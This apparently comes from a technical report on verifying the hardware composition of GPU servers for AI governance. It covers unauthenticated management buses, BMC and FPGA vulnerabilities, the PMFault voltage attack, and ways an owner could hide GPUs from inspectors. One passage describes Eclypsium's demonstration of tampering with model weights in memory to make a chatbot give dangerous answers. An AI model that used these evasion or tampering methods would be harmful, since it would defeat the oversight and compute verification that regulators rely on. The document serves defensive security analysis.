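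The researchers looked for weaknesses that a hostile host could exploit. A malicious device on the link should be able to see many of the same exposed fields in transit. IDE would hide them on the wires, but the host could still read them in the staging buffer. With TDISP, the device can access the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the buffer is no longer needed. This should also save time, since Intel and AMD both cite the extra copying as a drawback of staging buffers.

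The researchers assume an attacker who can reassign GPUs between virtual machines or physically remove them. Confidential mode is meant to protect data under those conditions, not to prevent a GPU's removal. In ordinary mode, a retimer could read any data crossing the link unless software had encrypted it for some other reason.

### Support in CPUs and GPUs in 2026

Server processors had hardware for IDE before the software was ready to use it. Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect in Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, and said customers would also need compatible devices and host software. In December 2025, Intel still expected the first production release to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026), which defines how a virtual machine and its host communicate about such devices, was still a draft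 in February. The DGX H100's Intel processors predate Xeon 6, so they lack this support.

AMD's bulletin on the December flaws implies that EPYC 9005 processors implement IDE, but it doesn't establish that customers can use the full SEV-TIO system. AMD's 2023 paper presents that system as a design goal that finished products might not meet.

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first Linux support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and kernel developers planned to add more in later releases. Under the design in a March 2025 kernel patch, the host sets up link security and assigns the device, then the confidential virtual machine validates the device's configuration and moves it to the run state.

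*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* expects NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to support direct access of this kind. But according to NVIDIA's release notes for its 590 driver, Hopper and Blackwell still supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers. An inspector of a DGX B200 running that driver should therefore not expect IDE to protect its GPU traffic, even if the chips have the hardware for it. A later driver could change this, so the inspector would need to check the release notes for the installed version and ask for evidence that IDE is switched on.

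In the GB200 rack, the Grace CPUs and Blackwell GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip version of NVLink, so IDE doesn't apply to the main path between them. IDE could still protect the PCIe links to network cards and drives.

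## What the management bus standards leave unauthenticated

IDE and TDISP protect the fast path between a CPU and a device. The BMC configures, monitors and identifies many of the parts along that path over separate, slower management buses. Commands on these buses can change a retimer's settings or a chip's supply voltage, and the BMC builds much of its inventory from the replies. The bus standards themselves provide no way to verify the sender of a command or reply.

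### I2C, SMBus and I3C

I2C connects many chips to the same two wires, one for data and one for a clock. According to *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023), a message starts with a seven-bit address and one bit that marks it as a read or a write. The chip with that address acknowledges, and the next byte selects one of its registers. If someone replaces the chip with another set to the same address, the BMC gets replies in the same format and can't detect the replacement.

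SMBus is a stricter version of I2C for managing computers. It adds an error-checking byte and a procedure for assigning unique addresses to plug-in cards. During this procedure, each card sends a 128-bit identifier, according to DMTF's *MCTP SMBus/I2C Transport Binding Specification*. The identifier is only a number, so another card could send the same one.

I3C is a faster successor to I2C. Tenstorrent's *PLDM Service*, which documents management firmware for an accelerator, describes the I3C controller assigning addresses to devices at run time. This prevents address collisions but does not prove what kind of device received each address.

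### MCTP, PLDM and SPDM

The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries longer messages between parts, even across different buses. A device called the bus owner gives each part an eight-bit endpoint ID, and bridges forward packets between buses. DMTF's *Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) Base Specification* (2026), a draft from February, leaves authentication and confidentiality to the protocols that MCTP carries.

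On SMBus, the sender writes its own source address into each packet. The error-checking byte detects errors caused by electrical noise, but anyone who alters a packet can recalculate it. Bridges routinely recalculate it because they replace the source address with their own. The recipient therefore cannot use either field to verify where a message came from.

The bus owner may not have a complete list of parts either. DMTF allows devices that don't use MCTP to share the same wires. It also notes that most devices with fixed addresses have no discovery mechanism, so someone has to enter those addresses in the bus owner's configuration. An undeclared device could therefore listen on the bus without appearing in any inventory.

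Fixed addresses give a hint about location. In DMTF's example, the system's maker knows which of two identical devices is at the front of the motherboard because it chose their addresses. The hint is only useful if nobody has since moved or readdressed the devices.

The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines what many of the messages mean. DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) Base Specification* (2024) covers inventory, monitoring and control, with temperature, voltage and fan sensors as examples. PLDM handles control through "effecters", which OpenBMC describes as the counterpart of sensors.

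PLDM also carries firmware updates. The BMC typically offers an update package, and the device fetches the new firmware piece by piece, verifies it, stores it and later activates it. DMTF requires a checksum in the package header but leaves verification of the firmware to "FD-specific methods" (FD means firmware device). A device can therefore comply by checking only for transmission errors, without checking the maker's signature. A device may also pass updates to parts behind it, over a connection that the standard doesn't cover. Support for PLDM updates is thus not enough to put a part in the third grade of evidence, which requires it to accept only signed firmware.

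SPDM's signatures remain reliable even on a hostile bus, but many parts on these buses have no signing key, so they can't use SPDM.

### What the buses reach on a GPU server

| Part | What someone could falsify or change | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity memory chip | A board's model name, maker or serial number | A signed report from a chip on the board, if there is one |
| Voltage regulator | The voltage a chip receives, or the reported current | A voltage monitor inside the chip, or a power meter elsewhere |
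| Retimer | Signal settings, or the reported firmware version | Errors or a slower link at the two ports; nothing obvious for a false version |
| Temperature sensor | The reading that the BMC uses to control the fans | The GPU's internal sensor |
| CPLD registers | Presence, reset and power signals | The host's operating system, if it finds a device that the BMC lists as absent |

The exact connections differ between boards, so not every row applies to every server.

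False identities and presence signals matter most for verifying a server's composition, followed by false current readings. An extra H100 can draw up to 700 watts. A false regulator reading might hide that draw on the board, but the server's power supplies would still deliver the extra current. The supplies also report over a management bus, and those in the DGX H100 have no listed root of trust. An inspector could avoid relying on these readings by putting a meter on the mains cable.

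A BMC may have very little information about a retimer. In Google's BMC code, a configuration file for a retimer on an NVIDIA GPU board defines a temperature sensor, a firmware version and a write-protection setting. It also lists NVIDIA as the manufacturer, although Astera Labs makes the retimers in the DGX H100. The manufacturer field in the inventory evidently comes from the file, not from the chip.

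Inventories can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. Intel (2024) lists several bugs that caused such errors in its release notes for the CPLD of an accelerator server. The management page kept showing a solid-state drive after someone had removed it. Another listing showed a drive in a slot where testers had not installed one. An accelerator's identity data also disappeared after a power cycle. An inspector who finds a mismatch can't assume that the owner caused it, and a dishonest owner could blame a similar bug.

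### How NVIDIA's BMC software identifies its platform

NVIDIA's BMC firmware relies on an identity chip to determine which server model it is running on. Singh (2026), in *nvidia-pcm*, describes the program that does this. Models in one product family often share at least 90% of their hardware but differ in details such as the number of GPUs or the NVLink topology. NVIDIA used to build separate BMC firmware for each model. With nvidia-pcm, one firmware image can contain the settings for several models, and the BMC selects among them at boot:

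1. A service on the BMC reads the identity chips over I2C. Each is a small rewritable memory (an EEPROM) containing fields such as the product name, manufacturer and serial number.
2. nvidia-pcm goes through its configuration files, comparing a field such as the product name with the value each file expects.
3. It uses the first file that matches, or a default if none does.
4. It saves the chosen settings in a text file, which other BMC programs read when they start. One setting tells the GPU management program which description of the topology to use.

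None of these steps authenticates the identity data. The program compares two pieces of text. It accepts data only from recognised reader services, but this shows which software read the chip, not whether the contents are genuine. Singh acknowledges that the data are only as trustworthy as the chip, and considers trusting the chip reasonable for enterprise servers, but an assumption to revisit if attackers might have physical access. The configuration files are better protected because they are part of the read-only firmware image.

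An owner with write access to the identity chip, over the bus or by hand, could change the product name to that of a similar model with fewer GPUs. The BMC would then load the wrong topology description and might leave the extra GPUs out of its inventory. The host's operating system would probably still find those GPUs, and they could still sign reports if a verifier knew to challenge them.

The BMC's signed firmware hash would not reveal the change, because NVIDIA now uses the same image for both models, which saves it a lot of testing. When every model had its own image, the hash at least showed which model the firmware was for.

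The program also has a fast-start option that reuses the model name saved at an earlier boot instead of reading the identity chips. With this option on, the BMC could keep its old settings after someone changes the board.

To close the gap, the BMC's root of trust could sign a hash of the selected settings so that the verifier could tell which model the BMC had selected. The maker could also sign the contents of the identity chip. Since someone could copy a signed record to another board, the record would need to include the public key of a chip on the original board, much as a platform certificate identifies a particular TPM. Data quality is a practical obstacle. Singh reports that some records have blank fields or encoding errors, and that their contents can vary between manufacturing batches.

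### PMFault and control of the CPU's voltage

Chen and Oswald showed that a bus command can undermine a chip whose own attestation is valid. They tested a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, an Intel server board on which the CPU's voltage regulator shared a management bus with the BMC and other parts. An attacker needed administrator rights on the host but no physical access. The host's operating system could reach the BMC through a local interface that required no BMC password.

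Chen and Oswald's main target was SGX, Intel's technology for running a program that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. A CPU makes calculation errors if its voltage is slightly too low. They lowered the voltage while a protected program was computing RSA signatures. In 253 tests over about nine hours, they caused 194 faults, and 66 of the faulty results let them calculate the program's private key.

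SGX attestation couldn't detect this attack because it covers the CPU and the protected program, but not the BMC's firmware or the regulator's connections. A verifier would have wrongly concluded that the program's key was safe. Intel had already blocked an earlier attack that used the CPU's own voltage control, and attestation showed whether that fix was in place. But the fix didn't prevent voltage changes made over the management bus.

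Chen and Oswald destroyed two CPUs by raising the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the specified maximum of 1.52. On an ASRock board, they could also switch off the voltage regulator, and someone then had to cut the server's power on site to recover it.

Chen and Oswald informed Intel and Supermicro in spring 2022. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and began looking into fixes for its 11th-generation boards. Its 12th generation, designed before the disclosure, already had protections. The 12th-generation board they tested accepted only signed BMC firmware, filtered bus commands and kept the regulator off the CPU's bus. Intel found its own server boards unaffected and didn't comment on the consequences for SGX.

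These experiments give a reason to check which devices can reach the regulators of any chip that signs evidence, though they don't show that NVIDIA's servers are vulnerable. Those devices may include plug-in cards. Chen and Oswald warn that a graphics card with compromised firmware could send the same commands, although a jumper on the Supermicro board disconnected the cards from the bus by default.

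### Secured sessions, write protection and bus filters

The SPDM secured sessions that carry IDE keys to PCIe devices could also protect PLDM commands between two components that support them. Secured sessions are part of the SPDM collection that ISO/IEC published in February 2026.

Device support is patchier. The SPDM 1.1 commands that NVIDIA lists for its network adapters cover certificates, challenges and measurements, but not opening a session. Sun's OpenBMC design also has the BMC fetch certificates and measurements, but doesn't mention sessions. Without a session, SPDM can identify an adapter but doesn't protect the other commands sent to it. The H100 does open SPDM sessions, but the ones that protect its data are with the host driver.

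A secured session also doesn't determine what the other party may do. In December 2025, DMTF released an authorization standard that lets a device check whether a requester has permission (DMTF, 2025). *SPDM Authorization* (Krishnamurthy and Phuong, 2025) gives firmware updates as an example. *SPDM Authorization WIP90* (DMTF, 2024), an earlier draft, also lists changes to sensor thresholds.

One mode of the new standard, in which a user holds a separate authorization key and the BMC only relays the user's approval, could suit a regulator. If the regulator held that key, the device could refuse any firmware update that the owner sent without the regulator's approval. Someone trustworthy would have to install the first credential, and the device would need a policy that reserved updates for the regulator. The standard also provides for clearing credentials, so the owner must not be able to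 clear them alone. The scheme runs inside SPDM sessions, so it can't be used on devices that can't open one.

Simple parts such as memory chips and temperature sensors can't hold a session, so they need other protection. Many memory chips have a pin that blocks writing. Wiring that pin permanently to block writes prevents changes over the bus, but the chip can still be replaced. Protection is weaker if the BMC can switch it off, which may be true of the retimer's write-protection setting in Google's file. Passwords may not help much either. The regulator on the Supermicro board offered a 16-bit passcode, which has only 65,536 possible values. Chen and Oswald recommend regulators with a hardwired voltage limit instead.

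Designers can also leave out the control commands. OpenPRoT, for example, supports PLDM sensors for its security features but no effecters.

A bus filter passes only messages to approved addresses or with approved commands. Intel (2021) offers one as part of Platform Firmware Resilience, an optional root of trust for servers with third-generation Xeon processors. Intel's release notes for the accelerator server show a filter in use, with an allow-list that includes an accelerator's MCTP address and an identity chip. ASPEED makes the BMC chips on the boards that Chen and Oswald examined. It also sells a separate root-of-trust chip that filters I2C in hardware, according to its *Root of Trust Security IC (PFR IC)*.

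Supermicro's filter is in the BMC, so it can block the host but not someone who controls the BMC's firmware. A separate root of trust between the BMC and the bus can block both. In Intel's server, the allow-list is part of the CPLD's firmware, so a signed hash of that firmware would also cover the list.

This kind of filter can't detect a false reply from an approved address, such as one from a replaced identity chip. NVIDIA's firmware inventories don't show whether the DGX H100 or the GB200 trays filter their buses or write-protect their identity chips. An inspector would need the board design or a test on the machine to find out.

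### Whether bus access adds to the risk

One objection is that authenticating these buses would add little, because an attacker who can reach them already controls the BMC or has the case open. Someone who controls the BMC can invent an inventory without sending anything over the bus, and someone inside the case can rewire the machine.

PMFault is a partial counterexample to this objection, because the attack required only administrator rights on the host. Supermicro's later board blocked that method, so the objection is stronger for newer designs.

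A change made over the management bus can remain after the access used to make it is gone. For example, an owner could use altered BMC firmware to rewrite an identity chip, then reinstall the approved firmware. The BMC would pass attestation but still report the wrong model, so a regulator who relied on it for the inventory would be misled even though every signature was valid.

The objection also assumes that access is hard to get, but the owner of a governed system runs the BMCs and opens the cases for repairs. An inspector can read the identity chips with independent equipment and compare the results with the BMC's inventory. A chip that someone has rewritten will return the same false data to the equipment and the BMC, so the inspector also has to compare the chip's contents with the board itself and with signed reports from the board's GPUs.

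## Vulnerability studies of baseboard management controllers

The BMC installs firmware on other parts and compiles the inventory, so whoever controls it can influence most of the evidence about a machine that its parts don't sign themselves. Researchers have repeatedly gained that control. For a governed system, the access they started with matters because the owner already has an administrator account. A flaw that lets a stranger log in mainly endangers the owner, but one that lets an administrator run their own code on the BMC, or install firmware the maker never signed, also gives a dishonest owner new ways to mislead a verifier.

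### Flaws in AMI's firmware

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware, MegaRAC, from American Megatrends (AMI), so a flaw in MegaRAC can affect servers of many brands. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists NVIDIA, AMD, Dell, HPE and Lenovo among the makers that use it.

NVIDIA has a team that attacks products to find their flaws before others do. The team examined an AMI firmware package that is common in data centres, working from a device's firmware image without source code. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine of them, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, published in June 2025. Moore (2026) dates the work to 2023 in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

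The most serious flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. Exploiting it was not difficult because the firmware lacked protections that have long been standard on ordinary computers. Other flaws required a login. For example, one interface gave access to the user database, where the firmware stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them.

The team then used the BMC to take over the host. Through the BMC's remote console, they changed the host's startup settings and got a command prompt in its operating system without a password. They also confirmed that the BMC could write to the flash memory that holds the host's startup firmware and settings, and switch off Secure Boot that way. A verifier might detect that Secure Boot is off. On the GB200 switch tray, for instance, the TPM signs a record of the Secure Boot policy, and that record should differ after the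 next restart.

AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices in parallel so that owners of affected NVIDIA systems could act sooner.

A later MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let a remote attacker bypass the login on the BMC's Redfish interface and has the maximum severity score of 10. AMI issued a patch in March 2025, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware before operators could install it. On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw in that catalogue. The listing does not show whether any of the targets were GPU servers.

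### Signature checks that accept altered firmware

Supermicro's newer BMCs are supposed to accept only firmware that Supermicro has signed. In September 2025, the firmware security company Binarly reported two flaws in the signature check, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. Both let someone with administrator access to the BMC install an altered image. One bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA's team had reported. Binarly said the other also defeated the BMC's root of trust. Supermicro released corrected firmware.

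These flaws show how the third grade of evidence, a part that accepts only signed updates, can fail. The owner of a governed system has the access the attack requires. If the update check lets an altered image through, a separate chip that hashes the BMC's flash memory can still expose it, because the signed hash won't match the published value. But if the root of trust has a similar flaw in its own checks, its measurements may be unreliable too.

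Moore found weak firmware checks at several other vendors. One firmware image appeared to have only an error-detecting code, which anyone can recalculate after changing the image. Another vendor's BMC read its verification key from a file that users could replace. Even so, he considers replacing the firmware harder than taking over the software already running on a BMC.

### runZero's study of 40 vendors

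Moore's talk presented a study by runZero, a company whose software identifies devices on networks. The study covered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, making it much broader than NVIDIA's. The researchers unpacked the images, converted the machine code back into readable source code, and had several AI models look for flaws in it. They then tried to disprove each lead. They ran six complete firmware images in emulation, and tests on nine physical servers from two vendors confirmed that some of the flaws let an attacker run code.

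The study produced 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity. Early press reports mentioned only "more than a dozen" new flaws. Most of the 123 require a valid login, but Moore also reports four attack chains, on three vendors' software, that let an attacker without a login gain administrator access.

Two groups of findings don't depend on the network at all:

- **From the host.** In OpenBMC, commands that arrive over the internal channel from the host run with administrator rights, and the BMC asks for no password. An operator can add a filter, but has to choose to do so. Whoever administers the host therefore often controls the BMC as well.
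- **From a part on the management bus.** The BMC asks each part to describe itself, and some of the software that reads PLDM replies trusts the lengths that the part supplies. In the case of firmware updates, this happens before any signature check. A counterfeit part, or a network card with altered firmware, might therefore be able to attack the BMC as well as lie to it.

There is less evidence on NVIDIA's own systems. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) lists NVIDIA's OpenBMC-derived BMC software among the products with login flaws, and Moore's chart of attack chains includes the BlueField-3 card. Neither source identifies a GB200 or DGX system whose BMC the researchers took over.

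runZero also measured how many BMCs outsiders can reach. Its internet scan found about 86,000, according to TechSpot, and 54% of them had at least one critical vulnerability. Moore's slides give a slightly lower count of 83,659, after he set aside 27,796 devices that appeared to be decoys set up to attract attackers. The table shows how the new findings changed his estimate of the devices that an attacker could easily take over without a password:

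| | On the public internet | In a sample of company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easy to take over through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Easy to take over once the new flaws are included | 22.9% | 29.2% |

A few days later, at the DEF CON conference, Moore's *Lights Out* also counted default and weak passwords, which raised the share from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies.

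Many exposed BMCs also have a flaw from 2013 in IPMI, an older management protocol. When someone starts to log in, the BMC sends back a value derived from the account's password, and an attacker can test guesses against that value offline. The IPMI 2.0 specification requires this behaviour, so a patch can't remove it without breaking the standard. Counts of affected devices vary widely. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports more than 36,000 from a separate study by Lava, while TechSpot gives runZero's figure as up to 75,000. Moore's slides list 24,129 devices that actually gave out the value.

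These numbers describe servers in general. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some of the affected devices are attached to a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password. A large AI cluster is less likely to be exposed this way, since racks like the GB200 NVL72 have a separate management network. That network keeps outsiders out, but the cluster's owner has access to it.

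Kerner described the flaws as largely unpatched in August 2026. In *Lights Out BMC Research*, runZero lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC and Supermicro, and promises to publish details of each flaw as its disclosure process ends. Some details followed on 15 September, when *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's version of IPMI. In the meantime, Moore recommends switching off IPMI and using Redfish instead, closing the internal channel between the host and the BMC, and giving each BMC its own isolated network.

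### Eclypsium's demonstration on an NVIDIA platform

On 29 October 2026, the firmware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which tampering below an AI model changed the model's answers. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), NVIDIA took part as a partner. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples. In one, the researchers altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that the attack takes less than a minute, that users wouldn't notice it, and that it isn't unique to NVIDIA's platform.

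The entry point was probably the host, not the BMC, although Lyngaas (2026) presents the work as an attack on hardware in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium lists management processors, which include BMCs, among several other layers from which someone could interfere.

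The attack also assumes that the attacker already controls something that can write to the host's or the GPU's memory. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes a "sufficiently privileged component" that changes the model in memory after the normal checks have finished.

According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this kind of attack. If the spokesperson meant protections like the H100's confidential mode, the reply is reasonable for a cloud customer who has switched the mode on, but less reassuring for a regulator, because the owner of a governed system can leave it off.

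Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises firmware monitoring for AI servers, which compares firmware with a database of 15 million known good images. NVIDIA's participation and the endorsement of two independent hardware security experts make the technical result more credible, but neither shows how often an attacker could get the necessary access on a well-configured server.

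Eclypsium's earlier post *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* argued that a backdoor in the BMC firmware of a DGX server could control the models running on it. Two separate experiments each support part of that claim. NVIDIA's team got from a BMC to the host's operating system, and Eclypsium changed a model's answers using privileged access to the machine. Neither experiment covered the complete route from BMC to model, so that route is still an inference.

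Changing a model's weights doesn't change which parts a machine contains, so the demonstration has little direct bearing on composition. It does illustrate that a check made when software loads can't detect what happens to that software later, a limit that also applies to BMC attestation.

### What a signed hash of the BMC's firmware detects

The table shows which kinds of tampering a verifier could detect from a signed hash of the BMC's stored firmware. The external root of trust on the GB200 switch tray produces such a hash.

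| What has happened to the BMC | Does the signed hash reveal it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the firmware with an altered image | Yes, if the verifier compares the hash with the maker's value | |
| Someone installed an old, genuine version with known flaws | Yes, if the verifier rejects old versions | Fuses that make the part refuse them |
| The current version has a flaw that nobody has disclosed | No | Independent review of the code |
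| Malicious code is running only in memory | No | Cutting mains power, then asking for a new report |
| Someone altered the stored settings | Probably not | A signed hash of the settings |
| Someone is misusing an administrator account | No | Logs stored outside the BMC |

A matching hash in a signed report identifies the exact firmware version on the BMC, so the verifier can check that version for published flaws, such as CVE-2024-54085, and require an update. Without a signed report, the verifier would have to accept the version number the BMC provides, which malware can falsify. An implant found on HPE servers did this when it faked a firmware upgrade.

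Code that runs only in the BMC's memory disappears when the BMC loses power, so an inspector can be sure of clearing it by having someone disconnect the mains supply. Restarting the host doesn't clear it, because the BMC keeps running. Sending the BMC a restart command might not clear it either, because malicious code could fake the restart. Even after the power has been disconnected, a dishonest owner could load the same code again once the inspector leaves.

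Altered settings are harder to deal with because they survive a power cut. On one vendor's BMCs, Moore found that an administrator could restore an altered, unsigned settings backup that made the BMC run extra code at every start. A reset didn't clear the change. It also didn't touch the firmware, so a hash that covered only the firmware image would not change. Moore confirmed the problem on about four generations of the product.

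It isn't known whether NVIDIA's BMCs have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's list of values for the switch tray's external roots includes firmware, fuses and debug tokens, but no BMC settings. A hash of the settings could be added, but a regulator would have to record its value at a first inspection because network addresses and user accounts differ between machines.

An external root of trust stores the attestation signing key in a separate chip, out of reach of malicious code in the BMC's memory. If the BMC held the key itself, code that took over after a normal boot might be able to use it. DICE wouldn't prevent this, because it derives keys from the firmware that booted, which was genuine.

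### What a compromised BMC could misreport

An attacker who controls a BMC can put anything in the reports the BMC generates. If the attacker loaded malicious code into the BMC's memory, its firmware hash would still be correct.

| What the BMC reports | How it could mislead | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Leave out a ninth GPU, or list a part that someone has removed | A failed challenge exposes a missing GPU; only other evidence, such as an inspection, exposes an extra one |
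| Serial numbers | Give a replacement part the old part's number | The certificate of a part that can sign; for a retimer or CPLD, the label on the part |
| Firmware versions | Show the approved version for a part that has another | A signed measurement, if the part can produce one |
| Temperature and power readings | Hide the load from undeclared chips | A meter on the mains cable |
| Event log | Delete the record of a restart or a replaced part | A copy that left the server before the deletion |

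The BMC could not forge or alter the signed reports from the GPUs or the external roots of trust, including the root of trust that measures the BMC. It could still withhold a report or, as the collector problem implies, pass the challenge to a genuine device elsewhere.

A compromised BMC could report any version number for parts that can't sign, and querying it again wouldn't help. An inspector could query some of these parts from the host, but someone who controls the BMC may control the host too, as NVIDIA's team demonstrated. A more independent check would be to read the part's firmware with separate equipment while the server is off and compare it with a copy from the maker.

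## Vulnerability studies of CPLDs and FPGAs

The CPLDs and FPGAs on a server board often control power, resets and presence signals. Someone who altered their bitstreams, the files that configure them, could therefore send false signals to a BMC even if it runs genuine firmware. Researchers have defeated FPGA bitstream protection several times, but they worked on routers and general-purpose FPGAs, so their results apply to AI servers only by inference.

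### What programmable logic does on a server board

| Job | How it works | What altered logic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power sequencing | Switches on each supply once the earlier ones are stable | Leave a part without power, so that it seems absent |
| Reset control | Holds a chip inactive until its power and clock are ready | Keep a working part silent during an inspection |
| Presence detection | Reads a contact that a plugged-in part typically connects to ground | Show a full slot as empty, or an empty one as full |
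| Configuration pins | Sets voltages that a chip reads as it leaves reset | Start a chip with other settings under the same firmware |

Presence detection is weak evidence that a GPU is installed, even when the programmable logic is genuine. The presence pin carries one bit, and any object that grounds the contact produces the same reading as a GPU.

Control of reset signals matters most for hiding parts. If altered logic only falsified a ninth GPU's presence signal, the host's operating system would probably still find the GPU on the PCIe bus. A GPU held in reset doesn't appear there, can't respond to a challenge and draws little power. The owner could release it after the inspector left. An inspector could find it only by opening the case, checking a signed measurement of the logic, or watching the server's power use between visits.

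The start-up code that OpenBMC publishes for the GB200, apparently for its compute tray, shows how far an inventory can depend on an FPGA:

1. The BMC switches on the 12-volt supply and holds the rest of the system in reset.
2. It releases the external roots of trust beside the tray's two FPGAs, and a tenth of a second later it releases the main FPGA.
3. It waits for both FPGAs to signal that they are ready.
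4. It restarts two management buses that are connected to the FPGA, and lets its inventory program scan them for identity chips.
5. It enables the main power and releases the system from reset.

This order would let the root of trust measure the main FPGA's bitstream before the FPGA starts. If an FPGA never signals that it is ready, the BMC logs an error and continues, because the developers have disabled the line that would stop it. A faulty FPGA might therefore cause parts to be missing from the inventory even if no one is cheating. NVIDIA's shipped firmware may handle this case differently.

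On eight-GPU boards, too, the BMC gets much of its information through an FPGA. A configuration file in Google's BMC code, for a board with two NVSwitches, assigns these items to the FPGA:

- the power state of a GPU
- eight PCIe retimers and their place in the topology
- power readings from ten sensors labelled HSC, which probably stands for hot-swap controller, a chip that feeds current to a board
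- write-protection settings for the firmware of the GPUs, NVSwitches, CPUs and BMC, and of the FPGA itself

Altered FPGA logic could falsify all ten power readings at once, which would help hide an extra GPU from anyone without a separate power meter.

Boards differ in which chip does each job. An old Intel server manual describes three programmable logic chips that detect processors, control power and resets, and handle parts plugged in while the server runs. Users couldn't reprogram those chips, but operators of a DGX H100 can update its CPLDs. On the Enzian research computer, automatically generated power sequences ran entirely on the BMC until *Declarative Power Sequencing using a CPLD* (Hässig, 2022) set out to use the board's CPLD for them. An inspector would need the board's design to know which chip's code matters.

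### How a bitstream is stored and loaded

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload it at each start, usually from a flash memory chip beside them. A CPLD keeps its configuration until someone reprograms it, as Regenscheid (2017) explains in a draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*.

An FPGA with the right hardware can check a bitstream before using it. *BOLT* (2025), a paper on secure accelerators, describes the usual arrangement. The maker creates an encryption key and a signing key pair, and the FPGA holds the encryption key and the public key. At start-up, the FPGA reads the encrypted and signed bitstream, checks the signature, decrypts the bitstream and only then configures its logic.

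A signature check alone reaches only the third grade of evidence. For the fourth, the FPGA or a neighbouring chip also has to sign a measurement, and where the bitstream is stored determines how easily another chip can measure it:

| Arrangement | How another chip could measure the bitstream |
|---|---|
| FPGA with its own flash memory | An external root of trust can hash the memory directly |
| FPGA that a microcontroller configures | A hash of the microcontroller's firmware also covers the bitstream inside it |
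| CPLD with internal flash | Another chip has to ask the CPLD for its contents, or the CPLD has to measure itself |

The first row describes the GB200 switch tray's FPGA, whose external root of trust signs a hash of the bitstream. The third row probably describes that tray's CPLDs, which have no root of trust listed. One reason for the difference in coverage may be that an external root of trust can't simply read memory inside another chip, and a CPLD with altered logic might return a false reply.

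A hash of the stored file also doesn't prove that the device is running it. On the DGX H100, new CPLD firmware takes effect only after someone cuts the mains power, so until then the stored and active versions differ. On many FPGAs, another device can load a bitstream through a configuration port without changing the flash memory. A full power cut before the measurement fixes both problems, at least until the owner loads another bitstream.

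Reading the configuration back out of the chip, as engineers do when debugging, would be a more direct check. But according to Ender, Moradi and Paar in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, turning on encryption in Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs blocks this readout on all external ports. Encrypting a design to prevent copying therefore also rules out this check, though an inspector can still hash the encrypted file in flash memory without the key.

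### The Cisco Trust Anchor flaw

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 to check the startup software of its network equipment. In the ASR 1001-X router, the module was an FPGA that reset the main processor if the software failed the check. In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, Kataria, Housley and colleagues at Red Balloon Security reported that nothing checked the FPGA's own bitstream, which was stored in rewritable flash memory. The FPGA could not authenticate it, and Cisco's update tool accepted any file.

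An attacker with administrator rights on the router's operating system could replace the bitstream and disable the reset. The router would then keep running altered startup software, and the change would survive restarts. A second flaw, in the router's web interface, could give those rights to a remote user with a login. In May 2019, CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* warned that several products were affected. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Cisco disputed that the first flaw affected the Trust Anchor, but CERT/CC's note says that the module can be bypassed.

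The researchers only had to change how some of the FPGA's pins behaved, and an FPGA has far fewer pins than logic cells. They didn't have to understand its internal logic. Pins also carry presence and reset signals, so a server maker shouldn't count on the complexity of the bitstream to protect those signals.

Cisco had released some patches and was preparing others at the time of the paper. Kataria and colleagues thought a proper fix required a hardware change, and noted that such equipment can stay in service for 10 to 20 years. They also criticised the lack of bitstream attestation while the router was running, and recommended continuous attestation of every part in the chain. A separate chip that signed a hash of the flash memory, like the one on the GB200 switch tray, would have exposed the altered file.

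### Starbleed and the flaw in its successors

Starbleed, which Ender and colleagues published in 2020, defeated bitstream encryption on Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs, and partly on the older Virtex-6. An attacker could decrypt a protected bitstream and forge one that the FPGA would accept. Earlier attacks had needed physical access and mostly costly equipment, but Starbleed needed only access to a configuration port. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) pointed out that the attack might also work remotely, for example if an attacker takes over a network-connected microcontroller that configures the FPGA. On a server, the BMC could be that microcontroller.

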